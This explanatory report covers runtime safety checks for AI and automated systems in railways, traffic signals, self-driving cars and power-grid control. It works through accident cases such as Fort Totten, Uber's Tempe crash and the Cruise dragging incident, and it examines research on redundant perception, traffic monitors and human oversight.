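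Train 112 was following in automatic mode. Its recorded speed command fell from 55 miles an hour (89 kilometres an hour) to zero at 4:56:41 p.m. and returned to 55 after 39 seconds. Less than a minute later, at 4:58:08, the third rail lost power in the collision. The operator of train 112 had pressed the emergency brake, but by the time the stopped train was in full view, there was too little distance left to stop. Nine people died, including the operator, and emergency services took 52 to hospital.

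Voting would not have prevented this, because three computers that receive the same false "vacant" reading will agree. An AI driver would have received the same command to travel at 55 miles an hour. A separate program that followed each train from one section to the next might have raised an alarm when train 214 left one section without appearing in another. A forward-facing camera would also have been independent of the track circuit, but it would have seen the train ahead about as late as the operator did.

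The transit authority had earlier warnings. In 2005, the same kind of failure caused two near-collisions near Rosslyn station, where archived data later showed that the problem dated back to at least 1988. The authority then introduced a better test for track circuits, but none of the technicians the NTSB interviewed was familiar with it. Crews had replaced a component of the Fort Totten circuit five days before the accident, and the better test would have exposed the fault. Staff had also come to treat track-circuit alarms as minor problems that needed no action, according to IEEE Spectrum.

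The design of the cars made the collision more severe. The rear car of train 214 pushed about 19 metres into the lead car of train 112, destroying 84 percent of the space in which passengers could survive. Investigators had recommended in 2006 that the authority replace or strengthen cars of this type, but the authority replied that strengthening them wasn't feasible.

### Which AI errors the older logic can catch

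Railways can use AI for dispatching, driving or obstacle detection. Their conventional equipment protects against mistakes in the first two much better than in the third.

| AI task | Error | Conventional response | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatching | Requests a route across one already in use | Interlocking refuses it | Delay |
| Dispatching | Sends a slow freight train ahead of an express | None, because the route is safe | Delay |
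| Driving | Accelerates towards an occupied section | ATP brakes | Delay and an uncomfortable stop |
| Obstacle detection | Mistakes a shadow for a person | None, so the train brakes | Delay |
| Obstacle detection | Misses a person on the track | None | Death or serious injury |

A freight train might need 20 minutes to clear a single-track stretch that an express clears in eight. If the AI sends the freight train first, an express that arrives just afterwards waits 20 minutes, when the freight train could have waited eight instead. The interlocking accepts either order because neither can cause a collision.

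A person standing on the track does not connect the rails as an axle does, so a track circuit reports the section as vacant and ATP lets the train continue. Some level crossings have radar, and some slopes have fences that detect falling rocks, but elsewhere only the driver can detect an obstacle. Driverless metros mostly avoid the problem by running on closed tracks, which would be impractical for most of a regional network.

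For a train travelling at 40 metres per second to stop before reaching a person, the detector has to recognize the person from more than 1,223 metres away. At that distance, someone half a metre wide would be about five pixels across in a camera with 4,000 pixels spanning a 20-degree view. Human drivers often can't stop in time either, so a detector could match a driver and still fail to prevent many of these collisions. At 25 kilometres an hour, a typical depot speed, the same formula gives a stopping distance of only 48 metres.

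### Redundant perception in safe.trAIn

The German research project safe.trAIn studied how to build a second detector into the perception system itself. It ran from January 2022 to March 2025 with 17 partners and, according to RAILTARGET, a budget of about €23 million. *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, the final report for Siemens Mobility by Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß, describes a design for detecting people and large obstacles in front of a regional train.

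The system divides the area ahead into three zones. It tracks objects in the outer observation zone but takes no other action. When an object is in the warning zone, closer to the train's path, the system prepares for a precaution or an emergency procedure. Anything that enters the danger zone triggers an immediate safety response. The system has to find the track before it can place these zones, and the prototype also used AI for this step. An error there could put a correctly detected person in the wrong zone.

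Several paths process the sensor data separately. They use different sensors, such as cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and different methods, some with AI and some without. A fusion stage then combines their results and tracks each object over time. One monitor checks the fusion stage's output, and another checks for objects that change implausibly, such as by vanishing from one moment to the next.

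A system that fuses data from several detectors needs a rule for when they disagree. Meller and colleagues combine an OR rule, under which one sensor is enough to report an object, with an AND rule, under which several sensors must agree. As a hypothetical example of the trade-off, suppose each detector misses one person in 100 and gives a false alarm on one kilometre in 1,000, and all errors are independent.

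| Rule for braking | People missed | Kilometres with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Either of two detectors | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 500 |
| Both of two detectors | about 1 in 50 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Any two of three detectors | about 1 in 3,400 | about 1 in 330,000 |

A designer could use the OR rule in the danger zone, where a miss could kill someone, and the AND rule further out. The figures in the table are valid only if the sensors' errors are independent, but heavy fog or a bridge pillar can hide a person from every sensor at once.

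The project tested its prototype on synthetic data and on recordings from a site in Berlin-Spandau, where the train approached dummies of people and cars. German TÜV inspection bodies assessed the concept and found its approach to proving safety plausible, with reservations because the system was only a prototype. The project did not aim to produce a complete safety proof.

Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, are more specific about what remained unproven. The project had listed 22 ways in which AI could undermine safety, and they report that it could not demonstrate adequate protection against four of them:

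- Synthetic training and test data may differ from real data in ways that matter.
- The AI may fail in rare situations.
- The AI's uncertainty may be too high, or the system may not measure it reliably during operation.
- Conditions on the railway may drift away from those in the training data.

The two accounts are hard to reconcile on uncertainty. Meller and colleagues say a core principle of the design is that uncertainty estimates pass from the sensors to the fusion stage, but Zeller and Schnitzer write that the project did not address the uncertainty concern. Most likely, the architecture included such estimates but nobody showed that they were good enough. Until someone does, a low reported uncertainty is a poor reason to let a train continue.

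### Driverless trials in 2025 and 2026

Meller and colleagues report that AutomatedTrain, the best-known recent German trial, relies entirely on non-AI functions to detect obstacles. The project, led by Siemens Mobility and Deutsche Bahn, presented its results in Berlin-Spandau on 8 September 2026, according to Railvolution's *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* (2026). A Siemens Mireo train had prepared itself for service, run its own tests and travelled without a driver from a depot to its starting station, reacting to obstacles on the way, according to Global Railway Review.

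That seems to contradict a presentation from safe.trAIn (2025), which assumed that only machine learning could do the job. The difference may lie in the task. Digitale Schiene Deutschland, the German railway's digitalization programme, limits AutomatedTrain's goal to preparing trains, shutting them down, and making shunting and stabling trips. A slow train needs to detect obstacles at tens of metres, and a conventional program that reacts to any large object in the train's path may be adequate. At full speed on an open line, the program would need a much longer range and have to ignore far more harmless objects.

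The Mireo combined ATO and ETCS with a safety platform called AVVO, which Siemens says handles selected safety-critical functions. AVVO is designed to put the train into a safe state when a fault occurs, according to Mediafax's *Tren fără mecanic, testat cu succes în Germania*. This helps if a sensor fails visibly, but not if every component is working normally and the detector misses someone.

A Siemens executive quoted by Mediafax described the demonstration as evidence that full automation is feasible on open railways. That claim goes beyond what was tested. According to Digitale Schiene Deutschland, the Mireo ran at Siemens's own test centre, while a second train collected sensor data in ordinary operation on the Stuttgart S-Bahn. Mediafax adds that commercial service must wait for standards and official authorization.

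Other projects also start with slow trains or keep a person involved. RemODtrAIn is developing remote control of trains in depots, with AI obstacle detection as support, according to Siemens Mobility and Deutsche Bahn's *Consortium Develops Secure Remote Control with AI-based Obstacle Detection for Train Operations* (2025). On Switzerland's Waldenburg line, a conventional control system now drives passenger trains while a driver supervises. Higgins (2026), in *Waldenburg Railway becomes first Swiss line to operate semi-automated GoA2 trains*, reports that the operator plans fully driverless movements by the end of 2026, but only in the depot.

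Copenhagen plans to go further. Its suburban railway has a contract for 226 driverless trains and aims for full driverless operation in 2033, according to RailwayNews' *Siemens, Stadler Confirm €3B Copenhagen S-Bane GoA4 Train Deal* (2026). None of these projects has yet produced field data on how often an AI obstacle detector misses people in everyday main-line service.

### Conflict monitors at traffic signals

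Signalled road junctions have their own version of interlocking, which engineers in North America call a conflict monitor or malfunction management unit. It sits in the roadside cabinet next to the signal controller and measures the voltage that actually reaches the lamps. Its table lists which green signals may be on together, such as those for opposite directions on the same road.

If the monitor detects two conflicting greens for longer than a fraction of a second, it disconnects the controller from the lamps and makes the signals flash. Depending on the junction, they flash red on every approach, or yellow on the main road and red on the side road. The signals usually keep flashing until a technician finds the fault and resets the equipment. Many monitors also respond to a missing red lamp or a yellow that is too short.

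Because the monitor measures the lamps, it catches a dangerous combination whether an AI program, a conventional controller or a short circuit caused it. As long as the monitor works and its table is correct, an AI that recommends signal timings can make a mistake without giving crossing streams of traffic green lights at the same time. Flashing signals are safer than conflicting greens, but they slow traffic and leave drivers to work out who goes first.

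The monitor has no rule against bad timing. An AI could give one approach a green light for only ten seconds every five minutes and cause a queue that blocks the next junction, without turning on conflicting greens. Preventing that requires checking the traffic itself.

### RADICS and a monitored AI controller

*RADICS* (Wheatman, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested a check of this kind in simulation. An AI trained by reinforcement learning controlled the signals on a grid of two streets by two. The backup was a fixed timer, set so that each car would have to wait at most once at a junction.

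One monitor measured the average speed of all the cars. Every ten seconds, another used the recent flow of traffic to simulate the next 100 seconds. The system switched to the timer if the average speed fell below 4 metres per second or the simulation predicted that it soon would. To limit repeated switching, the system returned control to the AI only when the measured and predicted speeds were both above 5 metres per second and the timer had been in control for at least a minute.

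The researchers trained the AI on 500 cars an hour entering from each outside road. Partway through the test, they cut the flow to 100 cars an hour on all but one of these roads for five minutes, then restored it. The AI had not trained on this pattern and performed much worse, even though lighter traffic should be easier to handle.

| Controller | Average speed before the change | During the change | Afterwards | Whole test |
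|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timer alone | 5.61 m/s | 5.90 m/s | 5.63 m/s | 5.65 m/s |
| AI alone | 6.23 m/s | 3.42 m/s | 5.47 m/s | 5.53 m/s |
| AI with speed monitor | 6.23 m/s | 4.66 m/s | 5.64 m/s | 5.76 m/s |
| AI with both monitors | 6.23 m/s | 5.06 m/s | 5.91 m/s | 5.94 m/s |

During the unfamiliar traffic, vehicles moved 2.48 metres per second slower under the AI alone than under the timer. The speed monitor halved that gap, and the two monitors together cut it by about two thirds. With only the speed monitor, the system kept returning control to the AI as soon as the timer had improved the traffic, and the AI then failed again. With both monitors, the simulation showed that the unusual pattern was continuing, so the timer stayed in control.

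Wheatman and colleagues call the second monitor a white-box monitor, which means it examines the AI's internal state to estimate its confidence, but the version they tested only simulated traffic. The experiment therefore supports using simulation to look ahead, but it provides little evidence about whether an AI's own confidence is a useful warning.

The evidence is also narrow. The researchers chose a traffic pattern they already knew would make the AI fail, and they acknowledge they hadn't trained it enough. The test measured speed at four simulated junctions and didn't measure crashes or injuries, so the reduction in severity refers only to congestion.

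Their method also requires that no single decision can cause a complete failure, because the monitor needs time to detect a decline and the backup needs time to reverse it. Traffic jams usually develop slowly enough for both. Wheatman and colleagues expect this requirement to rule out self-driving cars, because one wrong command can cause a crash before any average changes.

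## A second safety channel in automated road vehicles

A runtime check on a self-driving car has to respond to a single hazard, often within about a second. Many developers therefore build the car with two channels. The main channel, which usually relies on machine learning, recognizes other road users, predicts their movements and plans the drive. A much simpler second channel detects anything the car is about to hit, and it can brake or stop the car whatever the main channel commands.

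The arrangement resembles train protection but has less information. A train receives its stopping point from the signalling system, while a car has to work out where to stop using its own sensors, around people who may step into the road.

### From detection to standstill

The second channel repeats a short sequence many times a second:

1. It takes readings from its own sensors, or processes shared readings with separate software, and marks the space that objects occupy. It doesn't have to work out what each object is.
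2. It projects the car's path and picks out the objects on it or about to enter it.
3. It divides the distance to the nearest of these objects by the speed at which the gap is closing. The result is the time to collision.
4. If that time falls below a threshold, it overrides the main channel and brakes. The brake controller needs a rule that gives this command priority.
5. When the immediate threat is over, the car either drives on or carries out a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which is meant to leave it in a safe state, such as parked at the roadside.

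For a stationary object, the time to collision at which the car must brake is its stopping distance divided by its speed:

threshold = *t* + *v* / (2*a*),

where *v*, *t* and *a* are the speed, brake delay and braking rate, as for trains.

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 kilometres an hour) and the main channel mistakes a person standing in the lane for a shadow. With a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 17.1 metres to stop, so the threshold must be at least 1.14 seconds. The engineers set it at 1.3 seconds to leave a margin. When the person is 30 metres away, the time to collision is 2 seconds and the second channel does nothing. It brakes at 19.5 metres, and the car stops about 2.4 metres from the person.

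If a parked van hides the person until later, the car can no longer stop in time, but braking still reduces the impact speed.

| Distance when the second channel brakes | Time to collision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 m | 1.3 s | Stops 2.4 m short |
| 12 m | 0.8 s | Hits the person at 32 km/h |
| 7.5 m | 0.5 s | Hits the person at 45 km/h |
| 3 m | 0.2 s | Hits the person at 54 km/h |

Braking at 12 metres removes 64 percent of the car's kinetic energy. A second channel that braked only when it could prevent the collision would lose that benefit.

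The threshold also has to change with speed. At 25 metres per second (90 kilometres an hour) the car needs 1.76 seconds, but at 5 metres per second it needs only about half a second. A fixed threshold of 1.3 seconds would trigger a stop too late on a fast road and needlessly in a car park.

Time to collision gives no warning at all when two cars follow each other closely at the same speed, because the gap isn't closing. Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driving systems, has published a rule called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety that sets a minimum gap for this case. In simplified form, the gap is

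*v*<sub>r</sub>*ρ* + *v*<sub>r</sub>² / (2*b*<sub>r</sub>) − *v*<sub>f</sub>² / (2*b*<sub>f</sub>),

where *v*<sub>r</sub> and *v*<sub>f</sub> are the speeds of the rear and front cars, *b*<sub>r</sub> and *b*<sub>f</sub> their braking rates, and *ρ* the rear car's response time. If both travel at 25 metres per second, the front car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, the rear car at 6, and the response takes half a second, the rear car should stay about 26 metres behind.

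### Designs from Waymo, Zoox, Mobileye and NVIDIA

Developers make different choices about what to duplicate. Waymo has described separate collision-avoidance systems that brake if the main software fails to respond to an object, and a second computer that can stop the car if the main one fails. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has described a collision-avoidance system that runs beside its main software and checks the planned path for obstacles by different methods. Mobileye duplicates perception, using one subsystem with only cameras and another with radar and lidar, and intends each to be good enough to support driving by itself. These are the companies' own descriptions from before 2026, and their current cars may differ.

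More recently, the chip maker NVIDIA has described its DRIVE AV software, used in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, as having a learned model that drives the car and conventional safety software that runs in parallel. The newsletter Turing Post identifies the learned part as Alpamayo and the conventional part as Halos, although NVIDIA also uses the name Halos for the broader safety system underneath. Soares writes in NVIDIA's article *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV* that a version planned for future robotaxis also runs both kinds of software in parallel.

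These designs guard against different failures. Waymo's second computer helps when hardware fails, while Mobileye's separate subsystems are meant to catch an object that one type of sensor misses. The conventional software in NVIDIA's design can catch a bad plan from the learned model, but only if its own picture of the road is correct. NVIDIA makes a broad claim of redundancy in sensing, planning and execution without failure data to support it.

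The company also cites the CLA's top award from Euro NCAP, the European safety-testing programme for new cars. That award covers the whole car, including crash protection, so it doesn't measure how often the conventional software corrects the learned model. None of the four developers appears to publish how often its second channel overrides the main one, or how many of those overrides were unnecessary.

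### Uber's test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 with factory-fitted emergency braking that could have acted as a second channel. Uber had set that system to switch off whenever the computer was driving, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

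Uber's software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 metres away. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It switched its classification several times between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and each time it discarded her previous positions. It therefore kept treating her as a new object that was standing still or moving along the next lane, although she was walking steadily across the road.

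| Time before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 71 km/h | Radar detected her, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 2.6 s | 72 km/h | The software reclassified her as a bicycle and predicted that it would stay still |
| 1.5 s | 70 km/h | It classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 s | 70 km/h | It classified her as a bicycle in the car's path and recognized an emergency |
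| 0.2 s | 65 km/h | It sounded an alarm and began a plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 s | 63 km/h | The operator turned the steering wheel |

The software did not brake hard when it detected the emergency because Uber had programmed a one-second wait to avoid reacting to false alarms. During that second, the software checked the hazard again and the operator could take over, but the software did not alert the operator that the wait had begun. After the wait, it would brake hard only if it could prevent the collision without decelerating at more than 7 metres per second squared or increasing the deceleration by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. If it couldn't, it slowed the car gradually, even when braking hard would have lowered the impact speed.

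Removing the wait alone would have helped little. At the permitted rate of increase, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 metres per second squared, and only 1.2 seconds remained. A rough calculation from the speeds in the NTSB's report gives the effect of braking as soon as the software recognized the emergency:

| Braking from 1.2 s before impact | Impact speed |
|---|---|
| What happened | 63 km/h |
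| No wait, with Uber's braking limits unchanged | about 56 km/h |
| No wait, with braking allowed to increase four times as fast | about 37 km/h |
| The tyres' full grip, after a delay of 0.2 s | about 23 km/h |

The calculation ignores the extra moment the pedestrian could have used to get clear. Uber later allowed braking to increase four times as fast. It also removed the wait and let the software brake hard even when this would only make a collision less severe.

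The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight. With Volvo's system off, the operator was the only independent protection. Uber had stopped putting a second person in its test cars about five months before the crash.

Uber and Volvo gave two reasons for switching off the factory system. Its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, so each might misread the other's signals, and the brake controller had no rule for choosing between two braking commands. When Uber resumed road tests in December 2018, both systems ran together, because Uber had changed its radar frequency and agreed with Volvo on a rule for which braking command took priority.

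### Volvo's simulations of the crash

Volvo simulated what its emergency braking would have done in the Tempe crash, using video from the car to create 20 versions with different pedestrian walking speeds and crossing angles. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before it. With no response from the driver, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 versions and hit her at less than 16 kilometres an hour in the other three. At 16 kilometres an hour, the car would have had less than 7 percent of the kinetic energy it had in the real crash.

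The avoided collisions depended on the pedestrian's movement as well as the brakes. Slowing the car gave her time to walk out of its path. At 1.4 metres per second, a person walks 0.7 metres further in an extra half-second. Volvo assumed that she would walk in a straight line at constant speed. In the video, she looked over her shoulder towards the car about a second before impact. A person who stopped in surprise then would have stayed in its path.

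The simulation also assumed ideal sensors, which would detect at 50 metres that the pedestrian was on a collision course. It therefore tested the braking logic under favourable conditions, but not whether the system would have recognized a person with a bicycle on a dark road, which Uber's software had failed to do.

Two specifications in the NTSB's report give further reason for caution about the simulation results. Volvo's system could avoid or mitigate collisions with pedestrians at up to 69 kilometres an hour, and the car was travelling at about 70 when the system would have started to brake. The system could cut the car's speed by at most 45 kilometres an hour for a pedestrian or 48 for a cyclist. A car travelling at 70 would therefore still hit them at more than 20, which is hard to reconcile with simulated impact speeds below 16. Part of the difference may be because the real car was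 slowing for a planned turn, or the specifications may be conservative.

Physical tests support the general result. Thatcham Research, a British car-safety centre, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same car model, the same speed and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. In earlier Euro NCAP tests, another Volvo with the same generation of technology avoided an adult crossing the road when the car was travelling at up to 60 kilometres an hour.

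Volvo's system would therefore probably have made the crash less severe. Volvo chose the 20 versions to cover a range of movements and didn't weight them by probability, so 17 out of 20 doesn't mean the pedestrian would have had an 85 percent chance of escaping.

Uber ran its own simulation of the crash with its September 2018 software, which recognized the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to prevent it. The simulation tested a main channel that engineers had improved after learning how the crash happened. A second channel is meant to handle errors they haven't found yet.

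### False braking

Uber's one-second wait was a response to the real problem of needless braking. If a second channel prevents one collision in every 10 million kilometres but brakes needlessly once in every 100,000, the car makes 100 needless stops for each useful one. The channel still reduces total harm if the average needless stop does less than a hundredth of the harm of a prevented collision. This is probably true on an empty street but may not be on a busy motorway.

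Suppose a car travelling at 25 metres per second brakes for a shadow at 8 metres per second squared, with another car 20 metres behind at the same speed. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. The second car hits the first about 2.4 seconds after the false alarm, travelling 43 kilometres an hour faster than it. If the first car had braked at only 3 metres per second squared, the driver behind could have stayed more than 14 metres away by reacting in the same time and braking at 8 metres per second squared.

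A second channel can therefore brake gently while the evidence is weak and harder once more readings confirm the obstacle. In the example of the person standing in the lane, it could start braking gently at a time to collision of 2 seconds and brake fully only at 1.3 seconds. Gentle early braking lowers the speed from which the car must stop if the obstacle is real. It protects better than waiting a full second, but causes more frequent small disturbances.

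Readings from a rear sensor could inform the braking decision, but they shouldn't prevent the car from braking for a person ahead. A pedestrian doesn't have the seat belt, airbag and crumple zone that protect a driver in the car behind.

Uber told the NTSB that false alarms did not increase after it removed the wait. Its test cars were then limited to 40 kilometres an hour on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so this is weak evidence about faster or busier roads. Crash records across the population can show whether emergency braking in ordinary cars prevents more harm than it causes, but they don't isolate the effect of a robotaxi's second channel.

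### Minimal-risk manoeuvres

A car may also need to stop because its own equipment has failed. The best manoeuvre then depends on what still works. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, used five degraded states, which a filing by Cruise (2024) lists:

| State | Fault | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless fault | Continues until the end of the shift |
| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes its trip, under tighter limits if necessary, and returns for repair |
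| 3 | Fault that puts its ability to drive at risk | Pulls over to a safe place at the roadside |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving function | Switches to a backup and slows gradually while steering away from places such as junctions |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving function | Stops quickly in its lane |

In states 3 to 5, a more serious fault leaves the car with fewer places to stop. A car with a minor fault can reach the kerb, but one that has lost its main driving function may block a lane, and a crew has to collect it.

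In most of the early incidents that the City and County of San Francisco (2023) reported to the federal road-safety regulator, Cruise cars failed in traffic lanes and field staff had to retrieve them. The term "minimal risk" can mislead, because a stopped car may pose little risk to its passengers but still delay a bus or an ambulance, or cause drivers behind it to swerve into another lane.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

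On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian at about 35 kilometres an hour and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped for less than a tenth of a second. It then tried to pull over, a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk, and dragged her about six metres, reaching 12 kilometres an hour.

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, analysed the causes. Cruise published a redacted version of the analysis with a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on how Cruise had dealt with regulators. Smith (2024) points out that the law firm's clients include Cruise and General Motors. Exponent describes its analysis as independent, but it relied on data from Cruise and says it cannot guarantee that the data were accurate or complete.

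The Cruise car was doing about 30 kilometres an hour when it hit her. It had started braking only a quarter of a second earlier, which reduced its speed by less than one kilometre an hour. To avoid her, it would have needed to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, about when she landed in its lane. Its software had evaluated the predicted paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian separately, but not the possibility that the Nissan would hit her and throw her sideways.

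Cruise says its car "unavoidably" struck the pedestrian. Exponent says only that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her. Exponent's own timings leave some doubt about this, because the Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. Immediate braking would therefore have begun about two seconds before the last moment when the car could have avoided her. Exponent still concludes that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

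The movement after the impact is harder to excuse, because Exponent writes that an attentive driver would not have driven on without investigating. It traces the mistake through several steps:

1. Just before impact, the laser sensors that the collision software used could detect little of the pedestrian except a raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane.
2. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side collision, when she was actually in front of it.
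3. For a side collision, its rules called for pulling over to the outermost lane. For a frontal one, they would have called for an emergency stop.
4. The car was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map prevented the software from accepting that position as a place to stop.
5. The car moved off. A camera on its left side recorded the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected her legs but did not track them.

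As the car dragged the pedestrian, one rear wheel turned by a different amount from the others. The software's check for mechanical faults classified the mismatch as a malfunction and triggered an immediate stop. The car came to rest 8.8 seconds after it had first hit her.

Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The programs ran as designed, so a backup computer with the same software, sensor readings and map would probably have pulled the car over as well. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the manoeuvre "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury". Nobody can say precisely how much the manoeuvre added to her injuries, because the Nissan and the first impact had also injured her.

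Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers the collision software in 950 driverless systems. The company estimated that the defect could contribute to another collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles in total, so the expected number of such collisions was between 0.05 and 0.5. Ordinary driving was therefore unlikely to expose the defect in advance. To find it, engineers would have had to simulate or stage collisions with people lying in the road.

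Cruise changed the software so that a car in the same situation would stay still. The recall dealt only with behaviour after a collision, whereas NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, had been investigating more broadly whether Cruise cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. That investigation included two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

### Staying still or moving clear

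A rule that a car must never move after a collision would have prevented the dragging in San Francisco, but it would be dangerous elsewhere. A car that stops on a level crossing may have to move before a train arrives. After a minor collision on a motorway, waiting in a fast lane can lead to a second, worse crash.

Moving clear is an action like any other, so it needs a runtime check of its own. Before a car pulls over, the check could require that:

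- the car has located everything it hit, and none of it lies under the car or in its way
- the new position is clearly safer than the present one
- the wheels and steering respond normally as the car starts to move.

The Cruise car would have failed the first condition if the software had treated an uncertain location as unknown. With a correct map, it would have failed the second, because it was already in the outermost lane. The third condition might have ended the movement sooner, because the car's traction control intervened 3.8 seconds after the impact, two seconds before the wheel mismatch triggered the stop.

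When the car can't locate what it hit, staying still is usually the better default on a city street. Traffic there is slow, other drivers can often get past, and moving may crush someone. On a motorway or a level crossing, the danger from approaching traffic may outweigh a small chance that someone is under the car. A sensor under the car or a remote operator with a view from the side cameras could help determine whether someone is there. But a car that depends on remote confirmation may stay where it is for minutes, as some of Waymo's did during a blackout in San Francisco.

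## Human confirmation as a second check

A person can act as the runtime check by approving or refusing each action before it takes effect. NERC, the North American standards body, says the operator should have the final input when AI is used in a control room. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), a report from a US national laboratory, calls human oversight crucial. Some laws also require human oversight.

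Human approval protects the grid only if the operator has time to judge the AI's proposal, has some information that didn't come from the AI, and can refuse without making matters worse. If any of these is missing, the AI effectively makes the decision.

### Time to judge a proposal

According to Choi and colleagues, computers at about 140 primary and backup transmission control centres in the United States process data every few seconds, while the centres' operators make decisions minute by minute. Operators therefore cannot approve each correction at the computers' pace.

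| Task | Time available | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting a faulty line | 50–100 milliseconds | Set the rules beforehand |
| Braking for a pedestrian | About a second | Set the rules beforehand |
| Correcting grid frequency | Seconds | Set limits, and switch the AI off if it misbehaves |
| Relieving an overloaded line | Minutes | Choose from a few prepared actions |
| Planning tomorrow's switching | Hours | Compare plans and ask for new ones |
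| Scheduling maintenance | Days or longer | Review the evidence and consult colleagues |

*Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes a design for relieving overloaded lines. One program monitors the live grid for overloads and outages. An agent originally trained to control the grid alone suggests several switching actions, and the system acts only after the operator confirms one. The agent needs less than three seconds, which leaves the operator almost all of the available time to decide.

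Suppose the operator takes 20 seconds to notice the alarm, 45 seconds to study each suggestion, 60 seconds to compare the best one with other readings and 20 seconds to carry it out. With three suggestions, the process takes 235 seconds, just under four minutes. With ten, it takes more than nine minutes. A longer list may contain a better action, but the operator may not reach it before the line disconnects.

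Decisions made in advance are much easier to check. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* gives the example of air-traffic planners, who balance the expected number of flights against the available controllers up to seven days ahead and have ample time to review automated recommendations. Even with advance notice, there can be too many decisions to review. If a reviewer spent two minutes on each of the 500 outage requests that California's AI system checks in a night, the review would take nearly 17 hours.

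### Information from outside the AI

In the voltage example, a broken sensor reported 0.90 and the AI asked for a much higher target. The request was the right response to that reading, so an operator whose screen also showed 0.90 would probably have approved it, and the check would only have delayed the change.

CISA and its partners advise operators of physical equipment to train staff to check AI outputs against other sources, such as vibration and temperature sensors, voltage readings or their own senses. In the voltage example, a call to a crew near the end of the line might have been enough to check the output.

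An explanation from the AI is a weaker safeguard. It may show that the AI relied heavily on one sensor, so the operator knows what to check, but it can't show whether that sensor works. The agencies recommend that operators ask for explanations but consider it an open question whether current explanation tools are adequate for operational technology (OT).

### Being able to refuse

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

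Labelling data is very different from running a grid, but refusing advice can take much more effort in a control room because the operator has to find another remedy, perhaps while a line is overloaded. A tool that offers only one action therefore makes refusal hard, even if it has a "reject" button beside the "accept" button. Offering a tested conventional remedy as well would let the operator refuse the AI's suggestion without having to find an alternative from scratch.

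According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, TenneT's GridOptions tool gives operators evidence for and against each option. This is intended to make them use their own expertise and rely on the tool neither too much nor too little, but that is not a measured effect.

### Approval and supervision

NERC's principle is easiest to apply when an action waits for an operator's approval, so that a slow response delays the action. In many closed-loop systems, however, the AI acts on its own while a person watches, ready to intervene. If that person is slow, a wrong command stays in force. CISA warns that problems can escalate unnoticed under this arrangement.

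The agencies suggest a compromise in which the AI works alone until a safety threshold, a reading from another sensor or a change in the equipment's state triggers a request for human confirmation. In the voltage example, engineers might let the AI move the target between 0.99 and 1.01 without approval and require an operator to approve any target outside that range. The AI would have reached 1.010 at 12:05, and its next request would have gone to an operator. The target would have stayed at 1.010 until the operator answered, keeping the voltage at the far end at 1.040, within the limit of 1.05.

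Human confirmation works here because the target can safely stay where it is for a while. An overloaded line or a car in a junction can't be left as long.

### Automation bias and mistaken refusals

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. It can lead an operator to follow a bad suggestion, or to miss a problem because the system didn't raise an alarm. An approval step can catch only bad suggestions, because a problem the AI misses never produces a request for approval.

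The strength of automation bias among professionals is uncertain. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. The four all had experts do tasks that matched their work. Three of the nine also used experts on realistic tasks, and their evidence of bias was much weaker. Several of the other six paid online workers to judge matters in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, found that 20 of 22 studies used lay people or online workers.

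Trained people may be more careful, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at the US Military Academy. The public followed incorrect AI advice in 9 percent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 percent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The experiment didn't test whether people miss problems that the AI fails to report.

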